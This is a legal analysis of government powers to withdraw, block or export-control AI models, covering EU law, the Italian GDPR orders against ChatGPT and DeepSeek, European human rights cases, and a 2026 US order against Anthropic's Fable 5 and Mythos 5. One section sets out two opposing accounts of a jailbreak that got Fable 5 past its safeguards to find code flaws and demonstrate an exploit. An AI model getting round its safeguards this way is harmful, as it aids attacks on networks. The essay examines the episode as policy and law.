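Article 122(1) TFEU allows the Council to adopt measures "appropriate to the economic situation", especially when supplies of a product run short. The Council decides by qualified majority on a proposal from the Commission, and the European Parliament has no vote. The Council used the clause in 2022 to cut gas consumption and cap electricity companies' revenues, and in December 2025 to keep Russian central bank assets frozen. In 2025 the Parliament went to court over the Council's use of the clause for defence loans.

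A wave of AI-assisted attacks on banks or power grids could perhaps qualify as a severe economic difficulty, and the Council could act within days. But the clause suits a shortage better than a dangerous product. A provider would argue that the AI Act, which the Parliament helped to adopt, already sets the procedure for taking a model off the market, and that the Council cannot use an emergency clause to avoid it. This argument seems strong unless the Commission had tried Article 93 and failed, or the danger came from someone the AI Act does not cover.

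### Test cases A and B in EU law

In test case A, a French company plans to publish the weights of a systemic-risk model, and the Commission's tests show that the model can break into defended networks without human help. The Commission would probably order interim measures and say that the company had failed in its duty to reduce systemic risk. The company would reply that the Act excludes testing and development before release, so it could not yet have broken any rule. The Commission could reasonably answer that the duty would achieve nothing unless the company had to assess and reduce a model's risks before releasing it.

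The company would then argue that the order was disproportionate. If a Chinese developer already offered an equally capable model for download, a judge could find the order unsuitable. Otherwise the judge might well uphold it, particularly if the Commission limited it to a few months and let the company offer hosted access in the meantime. Once the weights were online, a recall would achieve little beyond removing the company's own copy.

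A university researcher who wanted to publish the same weights for free would be in a stronger position. The AI Act's market rules apply to supply in the course of a commercial activity, and the Act does not cover models that exist only for scientific research, so the Commission might have no power to stop the researcher. A member state could try a national law or an export control, but it would have to comply with Article 13 of the Charter if EU law applied to its measure.

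Test case B is simpler. The AI Act applies to an American company that offers its hosted model in the Union, and Article 93 clearly lets the Commission require the company to withdraw it from the EU market. The company could keep serving customers elsewhere. The Commission would need evidence from an evaluation, and a court would ask whether a narrower step, such as switching off the model's ability to act on other computers, would have been enough. Withdrawing one model for a limited time, from a market with many comparable ones, is a smaller interference than the one the General Court accepted in *RT France*.

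Users who lost access would have more trouble suing than the WeChat users who won in California. A private person can normally challenge an EU decision addressed to someone else only if it affects that person directly and individually, and the Court of Justice has read this so strictly that an ordinary customer almost never qualifies. A user could still challenge a national measure carrying out the withdrawal in a national court, and ask that court to refer the question to the Court of Justice. But if the provider simply complied, there might be no national measure to challenge.

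## National blocks in Europe and the courts, 2012 to 2026

In test case B, an Italian regulator used data protection law to get ChatGPT switched off across Italy, without needing a judge's approval first. This happened more than three years before the Commission could withdraw a model under the AI Act.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The GDPR lets each national authority limit or ban a company's processing of personal data. A chatbot cannot serve registered users without processing their data, so an order limiting that processing in practice shuts off the service.

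On 20 March 2023 a data breach at OpenAI exposed some ChatGPT users' personal data and queries. Ten days later the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, issued an urgent temporary order, which the other members ratified on 8 April. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) reports that the authority found OpenAI did not tell people it was collecting their data, had no proper legal basis for training on it, and sometimes produced false information about them. OpenAI's terms required users to be at least 13, but the company did not check their age. OpenAI blocked Italian users and offered to cooperate.

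The two sides met by video on 5 April, and the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions. OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April, after which the Garante would suspend its order. They included:

- a public notice explaining how OpenAI used personal data in training
- tools that let people in Italy, whether or not they used ChatGPT, object to this use and have errors about them corrected or erased
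- a new legal basis for training on users' data, either consent or the company's legitimate interest
- a screen that asked users their age and turned away minors.

The other two conditions, a plan for stricter age checks and an information campaign in the Italian media, had later deadlines. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reported that the Garante had lifted the ban by 28 April and was explaining why.

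The block lasted about four weeks and changed how OpenAI treated people's data, but none of the conditions for lifting it required changes to what the model could do. An authority that relies on the GDPR has little reason to keep a service closed once its data handling is lawful. A GDPR block would therefore work badly against a model that helps people break into computers, because the provider could meet every privacy condition and offer the same model again.

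### The fine and the Rome court

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for breaches around ChatGPT's launch and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. According to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, OpenAI called the decision disproportionate. The company challenged it in court, and on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the city's civil court, annulled the decision without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law.

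The court ruled only on which country's authority had jurisdiction. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company operating across the EU deals mainly with the authority of the member state where it has its main or only EU establishment. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so each national authority could act. In February 2024 the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as the company's EU establishment, nine months before the Garante imposed the fine.

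The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended by then, and said it had sent those still continuing to Ireland. Judge Damiana Colla found no legal basis for that distinction. She relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. On her reading, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already made a final decision.

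*Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the ruling, objects that the judge never showed how Ireland could acquire power over conduct that ended before the Irish subsidiary existed. If Ireland could not, no authority may be able to punish breaches from the launch period. The objection is serious for fines but matters less for an order to switch off a service, because such an order concerns what the company is doing now and the Irish authority could plainly issue one.

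The Italian authority would therefore struggle to repeat its 2023 order against OpenAI today. The judge named the exceptions: matters that affect people in only one state, cases the lead authority declines to take, and urgent provisional measures, which the GDPR limits to three months.

In August 2024, Ireland's data protection authority asked the Irish High Court to stop X from training its chatbot Grok on European users' public posts, and X agreed to stop permanently. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes this as the first time a lead authority had used such powers over AI. The case concerned training data, and Europeans could still use Grok.

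### DeepSeek in Italy and Germany

The Chinese developer DeepSeek had no establishment in the EU, so the GDPR's one-stop shop did not protect it. Its chatbot became popular in January 2025, and Italy's Garante asked the company for information on the 28th. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, that the GDPR did not apply to it, and that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores.

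The GDPR covers companies outside the Union that offer services to people inside it, and DeepSeek's website still worked for Italians who had already registered. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) imposed an immediate "definitive" limit on processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante objected to DeepSeek's incomplete, English-only privacy policy, its storage of data in China, and its failure to appoint a representative in the Union. Disobeying the order is a criminal offence in Italy and can also lead to a fine. DeepSeek had sixty days to challenge the order in an ordinary court. The order was still in force in March 2026.

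In May 2025 the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from the German app stores, stop sending users' data to China, or meet the GDPR's conditions for such transfers. DeepSeek did none of these. On 27 June the commissioner, Meike Kamp, reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025).

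Anyone may send such a notice. The platform must consider it promptly but does not have to agree with the sender. If it ignores obviously illegal content, it can lose its legal protection against liability for what it hosts. Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back* reported that Google had said it did not intend to remove the app, and that Apple had not answered. The app was still available in August.

Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* asks whether app stores should decide complex disputes about data transfers, and warns that a non-binding notice could make an app illegal in one member state while it remains lawful in another. Illegal transfers are also harder to recognise than illegal content, because a platform cannot see them by looking at an app. If Apple and Google had removed the app, German users would have lost it without an order from any court or regulator, and it would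 have been unclear whom they could sue.

### Why privacy law is quick, and where it stops

Data protection law became the quickest tool because the authorities already existed, could act immediately and did not need to prove that a model was dangerous. Nearly every chatbot processes personal data, and few companies had prepared the paperwork before launch. Even without a block, the rules slow model launches in Europe, according to a study covered in Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026).

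The GDPR is much less effective against a downloaded model. The Italian order against DeepSeek covers only processing "in the context of the DeepSeek service". DeepSeek also publishes model weights. Somebody who runs them at home sends no data to the company, and the GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities, so neither the developer nor the user would be breaking it. A company that runs the weights on its own servers must follow the GDPR for its customers' data, but the Berlin objection about transfers to China would not apply.

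An authority could act against the weights themselves by arguing that they contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that an authority could in some cases order a developer to erase an unlawfully trained model. The threat matters to a developer with offices in Europe, but an erasure order, like a recall, would not reach copies people had already downloaded.

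### TikTok in New Caledonia

France has gone further than Italy by blocking a whole service without relying on a statute. In May 2024, during deadly riots in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, the prime minister ordered TikTok blocked there. The territory's public telecoms operator blocked it from 15 May until the prime minister lifted the order on 29 May. The government also declared a state of emergency under a 1955 law that lets the interior minister block online material that incites or condones terrorism, but as heise's *Without a law* points out, terrorism was not the issue with TikTok.

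The human rights group Ligue des droits de l'homme and the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net were among those who sued. France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, at first refused an urgent suspension. According to the court's *TikTok in New Caledonia*, its judge held that the applicants had not shown immediate and concrete harm to themselves. Other social networks and the press were still available.

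On 1 April 2025 the Conseil d'État annulled the block, ten months after it had ended. But the judges accepted that a prime minister may cut off a social network in exceptional circumstances without specific legislation, under a doctrine French courts developed during the First World War. The Conseil d'État's *In exceptional circumstances, the government may temporarily suspend access* gives three conditions. The events must be particularly serious, and the interruption must be indispensable for dealing with them. There must be no technical measure immediately available that intrudes less on rights. The interruption may last only as long as the government needs to find and introduce such a measure.

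The block on TikTok in New Caledonia failed in court because it was total and had no end date. According to IRIS, a legal bulletin of the European Audiovisual Observatory, the prime minister had made the block depend only on the continuing disorder, not also on the lack of alternatives. He could perhaps have blocked TikTok lawfully for a few days while officials worked out how to disable some of its functions.

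Verfassungsblog's *The (TikTok) Ban Is Dead, Long Live the Ban* (2025) argues that the ruling could greatly enlarge the executive's emergency powers, even though the government lost. That worry is justified, because a future prime minister now knows how to write such an order, and an urgent applications judge may again leave it in place until the emergency is over. The French court approved in principle the kind of emergency power that the US Supreme Court refused President Truman in the steel case.

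### Blocking cases at the European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU's courts, would probably be stricter about the missing statute. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects free expression, allows only limits that are "prescribed by law". An established judicial doctrine can count as law if people can foresee how it will apply. Few people in New Caledonia could have predicted in May 2024 that a wartime doctrine would allow the government to block a video app.

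The leading case is *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012). Yıldırım, a doctoral student, kept his academic work on Google Sites, a free service for making web pages. A Turkish court ordered a block on another user's page, which officials considered insulting to the memory of Mustafa Kemal Atatürk. The telecoms authority could not block that page alone, so it obtained an order against all of Google Sites, and Yıldırım lost access to his own work.

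The Strasbourg court found unanimously that the block violated Article 10. Turkish law did not authorise a block on an entire platform, and the domestic judges had not asked whether a narrower measure was possible. The court allowed blocking before trial only under a strict legal framework and with effective review by a court.

The European Court of Human Rights case *Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020) concerned a Russian who ran a site about electronic publishing. His site shared an IP address with a collection of cannabis-themed folk tales, and it became inaccessible when the authorities blocked that address. The court compared blocking an entire website to banning a newspaper or television station. It criticised Russian law for giving the telecoms regulator too much latitude, since officials did not have to assess the effect on other sites, notify their owners or get a judge's approval.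 It also found that Kharitonov had no effective remedy, because Russian judges had not considered whether the block was lawful or proportionate in its effect on him.

The court decided three other Russian cases the same day, and Russia lost all four. The other three included blocks on entire websites over a single page or file and the wholesale blocking of media outlets (Voorhoof 2020, *ECtHR*).

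Users can sometimes bring claims too. In 2014 the court rejected a complaint from a Turkish user of two blocked music sites because he had plenty of other ways to hear music. A year later it accepted one from three law academics who had lost access to YouTube, because they used it professionally and no other service offered the same material.

### Derogation in an emergency

Article 15 of the Convention lets a state suspend some rights, including freedom of expression, during a war or another public emergency "threatening the life of the nation". The state must notify the Council of Europe, which oversees the Convention, and may limit those rights only as much as the situation strictly requires.

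The court usually accepts a government's claim that an emergency exists. After the attacks of September 2001, Britain derogated so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the court agreed that a state need not wait for disaster to strike. It still ruled against Britain, because the government was detaining foreign suspects but not British ones who posed a similar threat. In 2018 the court accepted that Turkey had faced an emergency after the failed coup of 2016 but found that detaining the journalist Mehmet Hasan Altan went beyond what the emergency required.

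A government that feared imminent AI-assisted attacks on hospitals or power stations might be able to derogate before any attack succeeded. It would need good evidence and a measure that fitted the threat. An order that barred only foreign residents from using a model, as the American order of June 2026 did on paper, would face the objection on which Britain lost, unless the government could explain why citizens were less dangerous.

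### Test case B: blocking a hosted model

If a European government ordered internet providers to block an American company's chatbot because criminals were using it to attack hospitals, it would need a legal basis other than the GDPR, which is not suited to that danger. In France, the prime minister could invoke exceptional circumstances but would have to show that no less restrictive measure was immediately available. That would be difficult if the company cooperated, because within hours it could disable the model's ability to act on other computers or close suspicious accounts.

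Under the Digital Services Act, a judge in any member state may temporarily restrict access to an online service at a regulator's request if its provider has persistently broken the Act and the breach involves a crime that threatens people's lives or safety. The restriction normally lasts four weeks. In August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (Buza and Vaithyanathan 2026, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*), so the Commission now supervises ChatGPT's most important duties under the Act. It is unsettled whether the power to restrict access covers everything a chatbot does beyond searching the web.

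A short block with a judge's approval and a published reason would have a fair chance of being upheld in Strasbourg, but an open-ended one would probably fail. Ordinary users could switch to competing chatbots, so the block would harm them less, and their position would be closer to the music listener's than to the YouTube academics'. The provider would have a stronger claim than these users. The block would also be less useful, because the criminals could switch to another model too.

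### Test case C: banning a download

A government that wanted to stop residents from downloading a model might block the site that hosts it. Blocking all of Hugging Face to stop one file would repeat the mistake in *Yıldırım*, because the site also holds many other models, data and research. An order requiring the platform to remove that file would be easier to defend.

A ban on running the model would affect people who already had a copy. To enforce it, police would have to search computers, and those searches would also fall under the Convention's protection of private life and the home. A French statute imposing such a ban would also face the Constitutional Council, which in August 2026 found unconstitutional parts of a bill to keep children under 15 off social media.

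Existing European law on hacking tools suggests a narrower offence. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime (2001) asks states to punish people who possess programs designed or adapted primarily for computer crime and intend to use them for it, and exempts authorised security testing. A law based on it could cover someone who retrained a model to break into computers and kept it for that purpose, but it would not cover a student with an ordinary open-weight model, even if that model could write the same exploits.

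## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from foreigners. Federal regulations already included an export control on model weights, but the department had stopped enforcing it a year earlier and relied on other powers for the order.

### The 2025 control on model weights

In the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule dealt with chips, but it also added model weights to the control list for the first time. The new entry, 4E091, covered the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models, meaning models whose developers don't release the weights.

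The entry applied to models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations or more. It exempted published weights, so a developer who released a model openly needed no licence, however capable the model was. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, because there was little point in withholding them from foreigners who could download an equally capable model.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS told its enforcement officials to ignore it in the meantime, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review both describe the rule as rescinded, but the department never completed the rescission. The law firm Pillsbury reports that in 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies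 for Congress, found the rule still in the Code of Federal Regulations. BIS had sent the White House a draft that would have repealed parts of the rule, but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

The department could therefore have tried to revive its own control on model weights, but it would have had to enforce a rule it had publicly condemned. A control on weights alone also would not have affected ordinary users of Fable.

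### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has safeguards that pass many requests about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model. Mythos 5, the version for vetted organisations, has fewer safeguards.

Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent his letter to Anthropic. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), citing a copy of the letter, reported that Anthropic now needed an individual licence to export either model to any country or release it to any "foreign person", and that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could apply for licences, but under the regulation Lutnick cited, officials must start from a presumption of refusal.

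The legal term "foreign person" is narrower than "any foreign national", the phrase Anthropic used to describe the order. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports* explains that the rule on releases inside the country does not cover permanent residents or "protected individuals", a group that includes refugees. A green-card holder could lawfully have kept using Fable 5, but a student or engineer on a temporary visa could not.

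Anthropic's staff met officials almost daily for the next two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to the organisations on a list attached to a second letter, and to their foreign employees. He also allowed Anthropic's own foreign employees to use it again. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed restricted, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

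On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that he based the decision partly on Anthropic's promises to look for security risks and report them, agree release procedures with the government for current and future models, and disclose any malicious use of Fable or Mythos. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the requirement back if Anthropic broke these promises or if circumstances changed.

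### Two accounts of a jailbreak

The White House adviser David Sacks gave the government's version on X the day after the order. He said a partner trusted by both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that he believed could make a cyber weapon work. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable 5, and it imposed the control "reluctantly" (quoted in Tom's Hardware) after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. Sacks said the government wanted to lift the restriction as soon as Anthropic had patched the flaw.

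Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. When a member asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, Kessler would not confirm it, but he denied that a phone call was the basis for the order. He said the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global (2026)).

If officials believed this, they had a good argument for acting quickly. A government cannot take back a capability once a foreign intelligence service has used it, so it may reasonably stop access first and settle the technical dispute afterwards. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* finds this argument persuasive.

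Anthropic says officials overreacted. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also said that Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and outside testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards before release, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release (iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

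Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on the day the controls ended, reported that Amazon researchers had found the technique. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration. It still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre tried both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

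The two sides agree that somebody got Fable 5 to do something its safeguards should have stopped, but they disagree about how much this mattered. Anthropic's evidence on that point is detailed but comes from the company itself, and the government has published none. Sacks made a specific accusation about the alleged refusal, and Anthropic has not answered it in either of its statements. If the government did give prior approval, that does not contradict Sacks, because officials could have learned of the jailbreak afterwards.

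Part of the dispute is over the standard for controlling a model. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes controlling a model for what it adds to capabilities already available from controlling it for any sensitive capability, however common. Anthropic assumed the first standard, and the 2025 rule took a similar approach by exempting closed models weaker than the best open-weight one. If the government was applying the second, Anthropic's comparison with eight other models was irrelevant, but those models should also have needed licences.

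### The power to "inform" one company

Commerce normally imposes a new control by publishing a rule. Some regulations also let BIS privately send a single company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it needs a licence for something it could previously export without one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. The June 2026 letter was new in covering all foreigners.

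Lutnick cited one regulation and one section of a statute. The regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a licence for "specific exports" when it sees an unacceptable risk that they will reach a "military-intelligence" use or user in certain countries. The text published by BIS lists China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela and embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea. The users are the intelligence branches of these countries' armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. A military-intelligence use is defined narrowly as developing, producing, operating or maintaining items on the munitions list or similar lists of military goods in support of one of those services.

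A GRU officer who asked Fable 5 to find a flaw in a hospital's network might not be doing any of those things. Commerce could avoid that problem by relying on who the user is rather than how they use the model, since the regulation also covers exports intended for the intelligence services.

A power aimed at about ten countries does not easily explain a restriction on citizens of all the others. The government's best answer is that the officer would hide his identity and open an account through an address in Canada or Germany instead of Moscow. Anthropic itself said that it could not reliably check nationality, and the regulation covers the risk of "diversion", so a worldwide requirement might be the only effective one. This argument has some force, but it would apply equally to any online service with foreign customers, and it would leave the word "specific" with little meaning. It also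 does not explain the restriction on Anthropic's own foreign researchers, whose identities the company knew, or on Britain's AI Security Institute, which was evaluating the models when it lost access.

50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1) authorises controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the main law behind the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The provision contains no list of countries, and its possible interim controls include a private notice to one company. But it covers only technologies that an interagency process has already identified, and Congress required that process to include public notice and comment.

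Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick on 18 June whether Commerce had followed this process. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), they also asked for the facts behind the military-intelligence finding and whether unrestricted models had the same capability. Kessler partly answered them in July, when he testified that the order had not gone through interagency review and that "is informed" letters did not need it.

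That may be correct for the regulation, but it does not help with the statute, which depends on the earlier identification. The regulation gave Lutnick a quick procedure, but only for a few foreign armies. The statute covered a wider subject but required a slower procedure. He seems to have wanted to use the quick procedure for the wider subject, and a court might well have held that he could not.

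### Whether a prompt and a reply are an export

Suppose a Canadian engineer on a work visa in Ohio asks Fable 5 to fix a bug, and the model, running on a server in the United States, returns corrected code. Commerce can require a licence only if this exchange is a deemed export of the model. Nobody seriously disputes the general concept of a deemed export, because ECRA counts a release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as an export. The dispute is over whether this exchange counts as a "release" of the model.

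Under the regulations, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals controlled technology or source code, or receives either in an oral or written exchange (Code of Federal Regulations' *Release* (2016)). The engineer's reply explains how to fix a bug without revealing anything about the model's weights, architecture or training code.

The Harvard Law Review cites two earlier BIS positions that favour Anthropic's users. When BIS revised these definitions in 2016, it explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because the technology has not been revealed to anyone. BIS also treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR, and a hosted model looks much like other cloud software.

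For a user in Toronto, the government would rely on another part of the definition. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export* (2016) covers any transmission of an item out of the United States "in any manner". Here too, only the reply crosses the border, not the model.

Commerce could answer that access gives away the model indirectly, because a rival can distil it, as Moonshot allegedly distilled Fable to build Kimi K3. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. Officials also feared that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to a single-source report. Anthropic says nobody raised this concern with the company.

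The rule on object code weakens this argument. The deemed-export definition covers source code "but not object code", so a company may give object code to a foreign colleague in Ohio without a deemed-export licence, even though a skilled person can often work back from it to something like the source. As the Harvard Law Review argues, if that possibility does not turn object code into a release, the possibility of distillation should not turn a chatbot's reply into one. Distillation also takes an enormous number of queries, and a company can watch for it and close the accounts involved, so the risk hardly justifies cutting off an engineer who wants help with one bug.

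The same exclusion could weaken controls on the weights themselves. Weights resemble object code in that machines run them and people cannot read them. If a court classed them as object code, giving a foreign employee in San Francisco a complete copy would not be a deemed export, although sending the file abroad would still be an export. BIS took the opposite view in 2025 by placing weights under 4E091, where the E marks a technology entry (software entries have a D). Rozenshtein also treats the weights as technology.

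### Controlled answers

The government has a better argument if it focuses on the model's output. The EAR define "technology" as information necessary for the development, production or use of a controlled item, and some tools for breaking into computers are controlled items. Rozenshtein suggests that if Fable 5 gave a foreign user instructions for building one, those instructions could themselves be controlled technology, and the user would plainly have received them.

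Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, which predates the order, argues more broadly that export controls can cover what a model writes. A description of a missile guidance system is equally dangerous whether an engineer or a model wrote it, and the legal definitions apply regardless of the author. The Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading American developers with straightforward questions and no jailbreaks. Every model produced information that probably fell under the separate controls on military technology in at least one category. The article treats the developer as the exporter because the developer decides who gets access, and notes that civil liability for export violations does not depend on fault. It also argues that the exclusion for published information probably would not protect a company, since an answer written for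 one user has not been published to everyone.

This theory is sound for individual answers, but Lutnick restricted entire models. In the public parts of his letter, he did not identify any controlled items that the models could help somebody build, and nearly everything people ask Fable 5 has nothing to do with export controls. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have to defend the blanket restriction as a precaution, by showing that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers. The order's legality would then depend on the disputed facts about the jailbreak. An order to block particular kinds of cybersecurity answers to foreigners would have been much easier to defend.

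Congress has given some sign that existing law does not cover remote use. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein reads the bill as evidence that the government lacked this power. The evidence is useful but not conclusive, because courts give limited weight to bills that have passed only one chamber, legislators sometimes vote to clarify a power that already exists, and this bill mainly targeted Chinese companies that rent advanced American chips over the internet. Commerce's November rule on that problem applies the licence requirement to the chips, which physically leave the country or stay in it.

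A judge would probably not simply accept Commerce's view. Courts no longer defer to agencies' readings of statutes, but they may still defer to an agency's reasonable reading of its own ambiguous regulation, and "release" is defined in a regulation. However, the Supreme Court said in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) that courts should not defer to a reading adopted for convenience in a lawsuit or one that takes people by surprise. An interpretation that conflicts with the 2016 explanation and first appeared in a private letter would be unlikely to receive deference.

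Commerce could probably require a licence before Anthropic gave a foreign person the weights. It might also have been able to require one for answers that help build controlled cyber tools. Its power over ordinary use of a hosted model was doubtful at best.

### Why the order was hard to challenge

A company that thinks an agency has acted unreasonably normally sues under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside decisions that are arbitrary, lack evidence or skip a required procedure. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* section for export controls exempts most of what the Commerce Department does under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) from that act's provisions on judicial review and public comment on new rules. Even if Anthropic had proved that eight other models did the same thing as Fable 5, it would therefore have had no ordinary claim that the order was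 irrational.

Challengers can still bring two kinds of claim. Courts are very reluctant to conclude that Congress has barred constitutional claims, and they will hear an argument that an official acted entirely outside the powers a statute gives. The second kind seems to fit this order but would be hard to win. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared such claims to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw at the end of an American football game. A challenger must show that the agency exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition in the statute, so showing that the government misread "release" might not be enough.

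Commerce does not publish its "is informed" letters, so customers had to rely on Anthropic's description until Bloomberg published this one four days later. Anthropic had the letter and had read a report that it believed was the basis for the order, but it said the government had given it only verbal evidence. If Anthropic had sued, the government could have claimed that the evidence was secret. Anthropic also had practical reasons to negotiate. It was preparing to go public, was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate blacklisting, and would have been suing the officials who could restore its products.

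Finally, Commerce could end any lawsuit's urgency by lifting the order. In an earlier case, the State Department had a policy of refusing a company's applications to export defence goods. After the department told the company by letter that it was ending the policy, the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, dismissed the appeal in 2007 as moot, meaning that no live dispute remained, and set aside the lower court's judgment.

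A challenger to the June order could have argued that its withdrawal did not make the case moot. A defendant who voluntarily stops the challenged conduct must show that the conduct is not reasonably likely to resume. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously allowed a man to continue his suit over the No Fly List after the FBI had removed him from it. Lutnick's withdrawal letter reserved the right to restore the licence requirement. Kessler then told Congress that companies knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not cooperate before a release. Given these statements, the government would probably have struggled to show that it would not restrict the models again.

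### Legion LegalTech v. United States

One customer, Legion LegalTech of San Jose, California, did sue. It makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, which it had built on Anthropic's models. The company is American, but some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. It filed its complaint in the federal trial court in Washington on 23 June and called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that a small company could not catch up with competitors that moved ahead in the meantime (The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026)).

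Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under both ECRA and the emergency-powers statute IEEPA (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). Its most important argument was that access to a hosted model is not a "release". It also invoked the Berman Amendment, but the amendment does not limit ECRA, so it would have mattered only if the government had fallen back on IEEPA.

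Legion was well placed to sue because the order described its Canadian developers' situation almost exactly, which made it hard for the government to blame Anthropic for their loss of access. Legion asked the court to set aside the order and said it would also seek a temporary block while the case continued. Anthropic was not a party. In response to questions, it thanked the administration for working to resolve the matter.

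Commerce lifted the controls seven days after Legion filed, and Legion then dropped the suit, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge ruled on that question or any other in the complaint. Legion could have argued that the dispute was still live because Commerce had reserved the right to reimpose the controls, but a small company that had its product back had little reason to pay for more litigation.

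### How a rule about foreigners cut off citizens

Lutnick had not ordered Anthropic to stop serving Americans, but they lost Fable 5 because the company could not reliably tell them apart from foreigners in real time. Wilful violations of ECRA can bring up to 20 years in prison, and a company can owe civil penalties even for an honest mistake. Anthropic was certain to make some mistakes if it tried to screen hundreds of millions of users. A general shutdown was therefore predictable, and probably the only safe response that evening.

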